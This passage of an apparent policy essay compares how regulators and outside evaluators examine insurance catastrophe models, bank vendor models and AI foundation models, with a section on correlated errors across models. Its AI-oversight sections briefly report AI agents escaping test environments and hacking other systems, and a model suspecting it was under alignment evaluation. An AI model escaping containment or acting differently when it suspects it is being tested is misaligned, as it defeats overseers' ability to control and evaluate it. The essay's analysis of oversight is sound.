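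### A public model in Florida and wildfire models in California

Florida also paid for its own hurricane model, built by a team led by Florida International University. Under *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, insurers must supply loss and exposure data for it within 30 days of a written request, so its builders do not depend on client insurers for data. The public model had to pass the same review as the vendors' models, and the Commission approved it on August 17, 2007, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds Meetings* (2007). Regulators can run an insurer's policies through it and ask why the vendor's figure is, say, twice as high. They can inspect every part of the public model, though it may also be wrong.

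California did not let insurers use catastrophe models for the wildfire part of home insurance premiums until the end of 2024. Before then, insurers had to use an average of at least 20 years of past losses, which was slow to reflect the severe fires of recent years. Under the new rules, they may use a model once the state's Department of Insurance has reviewed it, but in return they must commit to selling more policies in fire-prone areas. In 2025 the department completed reviews of wildfire models from Verisk, Moody's (which now owns RMS), and Karen Clark's company.

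Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, objected that the public still could not see how the models worked, although California law opens insurers' requests for higher premiums to public inspection. It wanted the state to build a public model. The department replied that its own experts could examine the models, and that outsiders could take part if they agreed to keep trade secrets confidential. A consumer group's expert might therefore find a fault, but a homeowner whose premium doubles still has to take the result on trust. In October 2025 California adopted a law to support developing a public wildfire model, which would help homeowners more if the state keeps paying to update it.

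### From compulsory registration to a voluntary registry

A review in Florida does little for a homeowner in Colorado, so the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, has been drafting a national plan for the companies that sell data and models to insurers. The plan has become much less demanding over the past year.

Regulators already have some power over vendors, because they can tell insurers not to use them. Jason Lapham, a Colorado regulator who chairs the working group behind the plan, gave an example recorded in NAIC minutes. A large vendor had failed to supply information his office customarily requested, so the office drafted a bulletin telling insurers that they could no longer use the vendor. The vendor supplied the information soon afterwards, and Colorado never had to adopt the bulletin.

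The first draft, NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), would have required vendors to register. After objections, the working group published a narrower version, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), in July.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Types of insurance | All | Property and casualty, such as home and car insurance |
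| Uses | Pricing, underwriting, claims, reviews of medical treatment, marketing and fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Registration | Required before insurers may use a model | Voluntary |
| Approval of the vendor's governance | Yes | No separate approval stage |
| Yearly attestation | By a senior officer | By a senior leader with relevant technical expertise |
| If a vendor withholds information | The state may disallow its models | The state may stop insurers from using its models |

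The attestation changed after Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, commented that a chief executive might not have the credentials to sign it. The last row matters more, because it shows that the July draft keeps the power that worked in Colorado. Even a vendor that declines to register can lose its insurance customers in a state if it refuses to answer that state's questions.

### What vendors would file and insurers would still check

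A registered vendor would name its owners and responsible officers and describe how it governs its models. The documentation for each model should cover its purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. Vendors would list the insurers that bought their data or models, so a regulator that found a serious fault could identify the affected companies within minutes instead of writing to every insurer in the state. On request, vendors would supply change logs and test results, including the results of any bias tests.

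Vendors would also have to notify the registry of material changes to a model, including its retirement. The draft sets no deadline for this notice and does not define "material". A poor definition could make the notice useless. For example, RMS version 11 raised the total estimated loss for six states by 8%, but raised Texas's by 81% and cut Alabama's by 32%. If "material" meant a change of more than 10% in the total, the vendor would not have had to report this update. A better definition would count changes for individual states or types of building.

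The July draft is also weaker on defects. The December draft required vendors to document version control and a process for reporting and fixing defects. The July draft mentions neither by name, although regulators could still ask for change logs. An insurer would want to hear about a defect even more than about a planned update, because it may already have used the faulty results.

Insurers would keep all their present duties. They must judge whether a model suits their business, validate and monitor it, make sure that purchased data are complete and accurate enough, and sign contracts that give them and their regulators access to the necessary information. Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada argued that the plan should also cover vendors that merely pass on government data. He described insurers that had used a vendor's records of traffic violations from several states without understanding which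 violations Nevada law allowed them to charge for. Because the mistake was in how the insurers used the records, checking only the vendor might have missed it.

### Industry's objections

The December draft drew letters from 23 interested parties. The main complaints, according to NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026), were that state insurance departments have no clear authority over vendors, that registration would raise costs and reduce choice, and that trade secrets would not be safe. Kristin Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association called the plan unworkable and feared that vendors with customers in many industries would be unable or unwilling to comply. The American Council of Life Insurers' *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) added that small insurers would suffer most because they are less able to persuade vendors to register.

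Consumer advocates thought these costs were exaggerated. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook compared a light mandatory registration to the forms any company fills in for a new client. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute wanted claims covered too, because regulators who receive complaints about payments often lack the authority to investigate the software behind those payments.

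The threat to leave the market is more believable from some vendors than from others. A company that sells only hurricane models cannot easily give up its insurance customers. Property insurance is a small part of the business for OpenAI or Google, and they might well give it up rather than answer to 50 state regulators. For this reason, AHIP, which represents health insurers, asked for an exemption for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

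The July draft largely grants the exemption through its definitions. It covers models built to develop insurance prices or to guide or automate underwriting decisions, and a foundation model is built for neither. If a small company built an underwriting tool on a foundation model, that company would be the vendor. It could describe its own tests but would know little about how its supplier trained the model or when the supplier would change it. An insurer that uses a foundation model to sort claims letters would get nothing from the registry, because the first phase doesn't cover claims.

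The worry about trade secrets grew more serious in June 2026, when thieves stole data from the NAIC's computer systems and the data appeared online (Hemenway, *NAIC Says Data Taken in Hack Has Been Published Online*, 2026). The registry would keep all its records on the NAIC's systems. The draft would limit the sharing of confidential material to states whose laws can protect it, but that does not stop a hacker. It would be safer to keep the most sensitive documents with the vendor and let regulators read them there, as Florida's site team does.

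In March 2026 the working group agreed to start with pricing and underwriting (NAIC, *Meeting Summary Report*, 2026). Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) describes the aim as transparency between regulators and vendors, not full licensing. On August 12 the group again discussed the July draft and the comments on it (NAIC). It aimed to present a version for adoption at the autumn meeting (Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues, *NAIC Report*, 2026). It also had a session scheduled for November 16 (NAIC, *2026 Charges*). Adoption would not make the plan law in every state, and some states might have to pass new confidentiality laws before they could see what a vendor had filed.

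### Who examines AI vendors

The European Commission has stronger powers over AI vendors than American insurance regulators would have over theirs. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, beyond reading the documents that the AI Act requires from vendors. It can also restrict the models' access to the market and fine vendors up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the first cases may be about the limits of the Commission's power rather than the models.

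Government institutes have expertise but usually no power to block a release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, with the vendor's cooperation. It found that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Early access gives regulators and customers advance warning, but the results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested.

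In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

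| | Florida Commission | European Commission | Evaluators inside AI vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | State law | EU law | Agreement with the vendor |
| Main question | Is the model reliable enough to set home insurance premiums? | Does the vendor comply with the AI Act? | How great are the severe risks? |
| If the answer is bad | Insurers cannot use the model for that purpose | Fines or restricted access to the market | The evaluators publish, and the vendor decides what to do |

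METR's staff are therefore like bank examiners in their access but not in their authority. A bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and the regulator that employs them can order the bank to change. Only the Florida Commission assesses whether a model is fit for its buyers' particular use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of October 20, 2026 shows what an outsider can learn from such access. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

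Someone who read only Anthropic's report could easily have missed the difference between a model that is safe because its training worked and one that is safe because it is not yet very capable. The same training may also make a more capable model safe, but reassurance based on limited capability weakens with every release. METR's conclusion applies to the models of July 2026, and Anthropic has since released new ones, so someone has to repeat the examination.

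METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have discovered this by testing the model.

Despite its access, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An examiner who sees every record still sees only what the vendor's tests could find. In Florida, the site team can compare a model's winds with measurements from real storms. Nobody has comparable measurements of an AI model's aims, so evaluators have to judge an argument built from indirect evidence.

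### Delay, capture and false comfort

Reviews take time, and foundation models are not available for long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available for about 14 months. If customers had had to wait six months for a Florida-style review, they could have used the model for only about eight months. Regulators could review a vendor's procedures for testing and changing models, as the NAIC's registry would, rather than review each version. But sound procedures can still let a bad version through. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update after its tests looked good.

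Reviewers may also become too close to the vendors they examine. Few people understand these models well, and many of them have worked for a vendor or may want to. An evaluator that needs the vendor's permission for access also has a reason to stay on good terms. The record so far is better than these pressures suggest. Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007) reports that in September 2007 Florida's Commission rejected nearly all the changes to its standards that private modelling companies had suggested. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's report a few days after the company announced new access for METR's staff. Neither example proves independence, but a reviewer too close to the vendor would probably have acted differently. Reviewers with a legal right of access would depend less on vendors' goodwill.

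False comfort is harder to prevent because it depends on the customers. Suppose an expert team has a 90% chance of finding a certain fault, and each of 100 insurers has a 5% chance of noticing it. If the insurers' checks are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the insurers stop checking because they rely on the experts, the chance of finding the fault falls to 90%. Independence is a generous assumption, since the insurers read the same documents and would tend to miss the same things. Still, expert review is most useful when it adds to the insurers' own checks, which can also find faults that appear only in one insurer's business.

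Some insurers would like the review to replace those checks. AHIP proposed letting insurers use any vendor on an approved list without further review. The American Council of Life Insurers, which also favoured a voluntary scheme, wanted registration to recognise a vendor's policies and management, not its individual models. If regulators adopted both ideas, an insurer could skip testing a model itself because the vendor was on a list, even though listing the vendor had not required a test of the model.

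## Errors shared by all the users of one model

The insurance industry can be fragile even if every insurer tests its hurricane model carefully, because insurers that share a model may all act on the same mistake at once. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that its users could not find. If ten insurers use ten separately built models, the chance that all ten models are wrong is about one in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰). If they share one model, the chance is one in 20. Each insurer's own risk is 5% either way, so its validation report would look the same.

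Sharing a model matters because insurers depend on one another. If one insurer underestimates its hurricane losses, its reinsurers pay part of the bill and competitors can take over its customers. But if every insurer makes the same error, the reinsurers face claims from all of them, and they may have used the same model to decide how much capital to hold. Correcting a shared error can also cause trouble, as RMS's 2011 update did by changing many insurers' estimates at once.

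### How insurers came to depend on the same models

The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, studied this problem with the insurer Amlin in a group of academics, insurers, brokers, the main model vendors, a rating agency and the Bank of England. One member, Amlin's JB Crozet, compared the danger to the American mortgage crisis. He told Leader's Edge (2015) that when lenders' models of mortgage defaults proved wrong, "the whole market went at the same time".

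*Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, explains how reliance can build up through decisions that are sensible for each firm. Because a few vendors build models for everyone, insurers have less reason to develop their own experts, and their managers may eventually be unable to criticise the model or work without it. Managers also gain little by choosing unusual assumptions, and consultants' surveys show them what their competitors assume.

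Regulation can add to the pressure on insurers to choose the same model. Supervisors may look hardest at models that give unexpected results, and Solvency II's use test leaves little room for a second model whose results differ from those of the approved one. Validation can therefore add to this pressure even as it improves each insurer's understanding of its model.

### A scorecard for reliance on models

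The working party designed a scorecard on which a firm rates itself from 0 (best) to 5 (worst) on ten factors. The firm multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results and divides by five to get a score out of 100. The weights came from expert opinion, computer simulations and a pilot experiment on underwriters' biases. The white paper gives this invented example:

| Factor | Weight | First year | Second year |
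|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, first-hand data | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Sufficiently detailed data | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Even reliance on several models | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Choice of models on scientific merit | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Choice of suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Time to question the results | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Checks on results that look normal | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Control of the modelling process | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Spread of insured risks | 14 | 3 | 4 |
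| Freedom from price competition | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Score out of 100 | | 61.6 | 57.8 |

The score improved mainly because new vendors entered the firm's market. To rate how evenly a firm relies on its models, the scorecard uses normalised entropy:

H = −(x₁ ln x₁ + … + xₙ ln xₙ) / ln n

Here *xᵢ* is model *i*'s share of the influence on the firm's decisions. H is 0 if one model decides everything and 1 if all the models have equal influence. The invented firm has three models, one with five times the influence of each of the others, so H is 0.72. If the firm relied on all three equally, its score would fall by 8.4 points. The scorecard's main weakness is that the score would fall by the same amount even if all three models had the same flaw. The working party intended the scorecard for self-examination and advised against using it for regulation, because firms would manipulate their scores.

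The working party's most useful proposal was an industry-wide stress test that assumes a major flaw in a major model. No insurer can run this test alone, because the outcome depends on how its competitors and reinsurers respond. The working party also wanted insurers to study disaster scenarios that do not come from a model, and to train staff for model failure as pilots train for equipment failure. It suggested checking randomly chosen decisions too, since people tend to look for errors only when a result surprises them.

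### A simulated industry with up to four models

In *A simulation of the insurance industry*, Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) simulated insurers, reinsurers, customers and investors. The simulation came from a project with MS Amlin, according to INET Oxford's *Systemic risk of modelling in the insurance sector*. They ran it 400 times each with one, two, three and four risk models in use across the industry. All the models were equally accurate on average, but each underestimated disasters in a different region.

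In simulations by Heinrich, Farmer and Sabuco, about 20% more insurers survived when the industry used four models instead of one. The number of uninsured risks halved and available capital rose by 50%. Bankruptcies that spread to more than a tenth of all firms fell from 4,212 to 1,561 across the 400 runs. The total number of bankruptcy episodes hardly changed, so using more models mainly limited how far failures spread.

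The simulation assumes that each model errs in a different place, and its results depend on this. It shows what diversity could achieve in that case, but not whether real vendors' models do err in different places. The simulated companies do not represent real ones either, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### How insurers combine catastrophe models

Insurers have been using fewer models. Among the larger property insurers in Bermuda, a centre of the reinsurance industry, the share using more than one vendor's model fell from 60.6% in 2011 to 40.5% in 2017, according to figures that Heinrich and colleagues compiled. By 2024 it was 13.3%, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025), down from 30.3% a year earlier. The percentages suggest that only about 30 insurers answered, so that last drop amounts to roughly six firms.

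In 2024, Bermuda's insurers added an average of 11.9% to the losses estimated by vendors' models, up from 6.6% in 2020, and 41.3% had built models of their own. The Bermuda Monetary Authority still warns that an underestimate in the vendors' models could affect the whole industry's capital.

An insurer with two models can blend them by averaging the losses at each return period. If the 1-in-250 loss is $141 million in model A and $245 million in model B, equal weights give $193 million. The insurer could instead average the probabilities, for example by taking half of its simulated years from each model. If the chance of a loss above $200 million is 0.2% in A and 0.6% in B, the blended chance is 0.4%, or 1 in 250, so the blended 1-in-250 loss is $200 million. The insurer can also vary the weights by region, favouring whichever model better matches measured winds there.

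Running a second model costs money. Cundy's *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study* reports that Dickie Whitaker, chief executive of the open modelling platform Oasis, blamed Solvency II for discouraging insurers from using more than one, because they must pay to get each model approved. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, rejected this and said its rules protect policyholders. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority told Cundy that it includes models from outside the dominant vendors in its own stress tests, which could reveal a shared error without making every insurer buy more models.

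Oasis reduces the cost by running different developers' models on one platform with common data formats. Two of the developers have also given away the tools they used to build their models. This openness may help more than the lower cost, because an insurer that can see how two models work can check whether they share assumptions.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose each model is right on average and its errors have variance s². If *r* is the correlation between any two models' errors, the average of *n* models has an error variance of

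(1/n²) × [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] = s² [(1 − r)/n + r]

If the errors of five models each have variance s² and are uncorrelated, the error of the models' average has variance 0.20 s². If the correlation *r* between each pair of errors is 0.6, the variance is 0.68 s². The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, is 55% smaller than a single model's in the first case but only 18% smaller in the second. Adding more models cannot reduce the variance below *r* s².

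*r* is likely to be high for catastrophe models because vendors fit them to the same historical storms and read the same research. Vendors may make similar errors even when they work separately. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party cites an experiment in which programmers independently wrote software for the same task and made similar errors in the same places.

The formula also assumes that the models' errors average out to zero, but vendors can share a bias. All three main vendors overestimated hurricane losses for 2006 to 2010 after they introduced near-term storm rates, so blending their results would have left much of the error in place. In 2024, 73.9% of Bermuda's insurers used near-term rates, and counting the vendors would not reveal that shared assumption.

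Averaging the results of several models also fails when they all leave out the same thing. In 2011 Thailand's worst floods in 50 years hit many industrial estates at once, and companies elsewhere lost income because their suppliers had stopped work. Catastrophe models did not cover that kind of loss. Lloyd's estimated its share of the floods' cost at £1.4 billion.

### Different language models, same wrong answers

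The largest hurricanes are too rare for anyone to measure *r* directly. Language models are easier to study because many of them have answered the same thousands of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
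|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often in the Hugging Face data and 2.2 points more often in HELM. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

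These percentages are not values of *r*, so they do not belong in the variance formula. They may also overstate the problem, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and because good models will agree on a correct answer that a faulty answer key marks wrong. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may no longer hold. But Goel and colleagues, using a different measure in 2025, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

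Shared errors weaken the common safeguard of having one AI model check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

A deployer can measure how many errors two models share by testing both on its own cases. Suppose an insurer finds that two vendors' models each misclassify 20 of its 400 test letters. If their errors were independent, the models would share about one. If they share 12, the correlation between their errors is about 0.58, and the second model can catch only eight of the first one's 20 mistakes.

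### Job applicants whom every employer rejects

Correlated errors can also harm people who never chose the model. If every lender uses the same credit model, an applicant whom it wrongly rejects has no other lender to turn to. Bommasani and colleagues gave this concern its best-known name, outcome homogenisation, in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022). They considered firms' use of shared components as one possible cause.

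Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 60 real CVs, 30 job descriptions and 20 language models. In one experiment, each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest for the same job. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) of applicants would get no interview. When employers picked their language models at random, about 20% got no interview. If all the employers used the same model, they would choose the same quarter of applicants and interview none of the other 75%.

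Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the right figure is not zero. Employers also have posts to fill, and if their first choice goes elsewhere, they make another offer. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation in which 30 employers each hired one person. This time, applicants who got jobs were most likely to get one they preferred when every employer used the same model, because the favoured applicants had many offers to choose from.

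A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to all 30 employers was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random. A shared model is still unfair to applicants it misjudges, because they are at a disadvantage with every employer, but these results show that adding more models will not help every applicant.

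### When one good model beats several poor ones

Employers fared worst when they all used the same model, and were then less likely to hire the applicants whom human reviewers had rated highest. They did best when they used each AI developer's latest model rather than choosing at random from all 20 models. The latest models made more similar errors, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

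Whether an average of poorer models is more accurate than one good model depends on how correlated their errors are. Suppose a good model has an error variance of 1 and five poorer ones each have a variance of 2. If the poorer models' errors are independent, their average has a variance of 0.40, which is lower than the good model's. If each pair of those errors has a correlation of 0.6, the average has a variance of 1.36, which is higher than the good model's. Combining the good model with a poorer one in a weighted average helps only if the correlation between their errors is below the ratio of the good model's typical error to the poorer one's. If the poorer model's errors are typically twice as large, the correlation must be below 0.5.

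A firm that needs the best answer should therefore not add weak models for the sake of variety. EIOPA made a similar point to Cundy when it said supervisors cannot judge insurers only by the number of models they use. But a supervisor must also consider what happens if the best model fails. Heinrich and colleagues argue that an industry may benefit from several models even if one vendor's model is better than the rest, because firms that use different models may survive that model's mistakes. Individual insurers have little reason to pay for that benefit, since it mostly goes to others.

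### Whether critical-supplier rules reach AI vendors

Financial authorities have become more concerned about reliance on a few AI vendors. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that AI could expose institutions to shared risks even if they used it for different tasks. The research called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

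Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. Their unnamed sources also expected closer attention to banks' dependence on outside technology companies.

The EU and Britain can supervise some of these companies directly. In November 2025 European authorities named 19 companies as critical suppliers under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The list includes Microsoft and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials said on December 2, 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future but gave no timetable (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026). Britain has overseen its first critical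 third parties, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, since July 13, 2026 (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026).

These rules therefore only partly cover AI laboratories. Google is both a designated cloud company and a model vendor. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, but a supervisor that oversees Microsoft's cloud does not get the same access to OpenAI, which trains the models and decides when to change them.

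Designating an AI laboratory under DORA would let overseers request information from it, inspect it and issue recommendations. This would help most with outages and cyberattacks, because DORA is mainly about keeping financial firms' technology running. A bank can keep working when one vendor's servers fail by switching to another vendor, but switching will not help if both vendors' models misjudge the same borrowers.

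## What bank supervisors ask of banks that use vendor AI

A bank can check whether a vendor's model is wrong about its borrowers by comparing the model's predictions with what the borrowers later did. American supervisors asked banks to do this in 2011, in guidance that also set out what to demand from vendors. In April 2026 they replaced it with shorter, less demanding guidance that excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents. American banks now have more official advice on buying a simple credit-scoring formula than on buying access to a foundation model.

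### The 2011 guidance on vendor models

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the 2011 guidance together. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's label. The supervisors accepted that vendors would keep some of their code secret but still expected banks to apply the same principles to bought models as to their own (OCC, 2011).

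Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which small businesses will fail to repay a loan. Under SR 11-7, the bank should first get from the vendor an explanation of the model's design and intended use, test results, and a clear statement of the model's limits and of the uses that could cause problems. If the vendor built the model from data on city shops and the bank lends to farms, the bank should check whether the data represent its own borrowers.

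The bank should then validate its own use of the model. Even without the code, it can change one input at a time to see how the prediction moves, and compare the predictions with another model's. After launch, it should keep checking the predictions against its own results. If the model predicts that 2% of 1,000 loans will default, the bank should expect about 20 defaults. If defaults were independent, that number would typically vary by about 4.4 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), and a correct model would have less than a 1% chance of producing 32 or more. But borrowers tend to default together in a recession, so the bank should also check how a rival model did on the same loans before it blames the vendor.

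The supervisors also wanted banks to prepare for losing the vendor. A bank should keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, in case either side ended the contract or the vendor went out of business. It should also have a contingency plan in case the model became unavailable. This advice is even more relevant to foundation models than to the models of 2011, since vendors now often retire foundation models after a year or so.

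Under the guidance, banks were to review every model at least once a year and validate material changes. If validation found significant deficiencies, they should stop using the model or strictly limit its use until it was fixed. The guidance also listed duties for vendors, such as monitoring their models' performance and disclosing the results to clients. But supervisors addressed the guidance to banks, so these duties affected a vendor only when a customer insisted on them.

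### What the April 2026 guidance kept and dropped

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the change to 15 years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The table compares the two documents' expectations for vendor models, using the text in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

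| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vendor | Have a suitable selection process | Not mentioned |
| Design | Require the vendor to explain the components, design and intended use | Develop an understanding of the design, its soundness and the development data |
| Test results and limits | The vendor should supply test results and state where use may be problematic | Understand the model's performance |
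| Hidden code | Rely more on varying the inputs and comparing with other models | Accepts that the bank may not get the code, data or methodology |
| Validation | Validate the bank's own use | Validate the product, with the bank's staff or outsiders |
| Customisation | Document and justify it | Document, justify and evaluate it |
| After launch | Monitor with the bank's own outcomes, while the vendor monitors too and tells its clients | Monitor and analyse outcomes to check that the model is still accurate and fit for purpose |
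| Knowledge of the model | Keep as much as possible in-house | Not mentioned |
| Loss of the vendor | Have a contingency plan | Not mentioned |

SR 26-2 keeps most of what earlier guidance expected of banks. A bank that follows it will still try to understand the small-business model, validate it and compare its predictions with actual defaults. But almost all of what the earlier guidance expected of vendors is gone. SR 26-2 has no equivalent of the line about supplying test results, which a bank could once show a reluctant vendor.

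Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, describes the new approach to vendors as a lighter touch. It advises banks that depend heavily on third-party models to think carefully before taking advantage of the guidance's omission of contingency planning. The advice is sound, because the risk of losing a vendor's model has grown since 2011.

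Some of the added flexibility makes sense. SR 26-2 does not require a yearly review and lets the timing of validation depend on how often a model changes, among other things. A yearly review would be too infrequent for a model that the vendor updates every two months and wasteful for one that has not changed in five years. The guidance also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, if the bank gives closer attention to the model's limits and sets suitable controls.

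### The $30 billion threshold

The three agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The Federal Reserve and the OCC set no such threshold in 2011, and the FDIC used $1 billion when it adopted SR 11-7 in 2017. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that $30 billion appears to match the OCC's dividing line for community banks. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank if its models are numerous and complex or if it does business outside traditional community banking.

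Size is a poor guide to how much a bank depends on a vendor's model. A bank with $20 billion in assets might have $14 billion in loans and $2 billion in capital. If it uses a vendor's model to choose all its borrowers, and the model understates losses by one percentage point, the bank will lose an extra $140 million, or 7% of its capital. A bank ten times larger with the same proportions would also lose 7%. Supervisors have reason to worry more about the larger bank, since its failure would hurt more people. But the smaller bank is probably less able to build its own model or hire people who can examine a vendor's, like the hospitals that depended most on vendors' predictive tools and tested them least.

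### Guidance without criticism

According to the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. SR 11-7 was not legally binding either, but it referred repeatedly to supervisory expectations. Sullivan & Cromwell note that this left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it.

Under a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound" practices that result from poor management of model risk. On August 27, 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised a rule that defines such practices and sets standards for the formal findings that examiners issue. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes this as a higher bar. When the agencies proposed the rule in October 2025, Travis Hill, the FDIC's acting chairman, said examiners must prioritise material risks over "a litany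 of process-related items".

Suppose a bank never validates its small-business lending model. While the loans perform well, an examiner will find it hard to object, because the missing validation looks like a process-related item. The examiner can act once losses threaten the bank, but validation would have been most useful before the bank made the loans. SR 26-2 therefore relies on banks to validate out of self-interest. Many large banks will, because they already have the staff and procedures they built for SR 11-7, but a bank that is new to AI has less reason to start.

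### Generative AI and agents left outside

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance in a footnote because they consider these models "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they tell banks to use their general risk management and governance practices to determine the right controls for anything the guidance does not cover. As Sullivan & Cromwell stress, the tools are therefore not exempt from supervision.

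Many uses of a foundation model would probably have fallen outside SR 26-2 even without the footnote. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and a system that summarises complaints or drafts letters does not produce estimates. The footnote matters more when a foundation model replaces an older model. SR 26-2 applies when a bank scores loan applicants with a statistical formula. If the bank replaces that formula with a foundation model that reads the whole application and recommends a decision, SR 26-2 no longer applies, although the new model is harder to understand and its vendor may change it more often. Fair-lending law covers both systems but doesn't specify how to validate them.

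The exclusion had a reasonable motive. SR 11-7 was written for models that give the same answer to the same input and whose assumptions a specialist can list. Requiring a bank to assess a foundation model's "conceptual soundness" in that sense would mean asking for something even the vendor can't supply. However, the most practical parts of both documents would carry over easily. A bank can test a foundation model on its own cases, monitor the results and set limits on its use without knowing anything about the weights.

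The agencies said in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the guidance, that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request only collects views, so any new guidance based on the answers would come later.

### The OCC's examiner framework for "super intelligence"

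On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order of that autumn, and it covers what American law had called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots. The OCC says the framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already covers other AI systems. It also says it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

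The framework has 16 components, from privacy to internal audit. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Ranking AI systems by the consequences of failure is better than ranking them by how advanced they are, and it doesn't require the bank to see inside the vendor's model.

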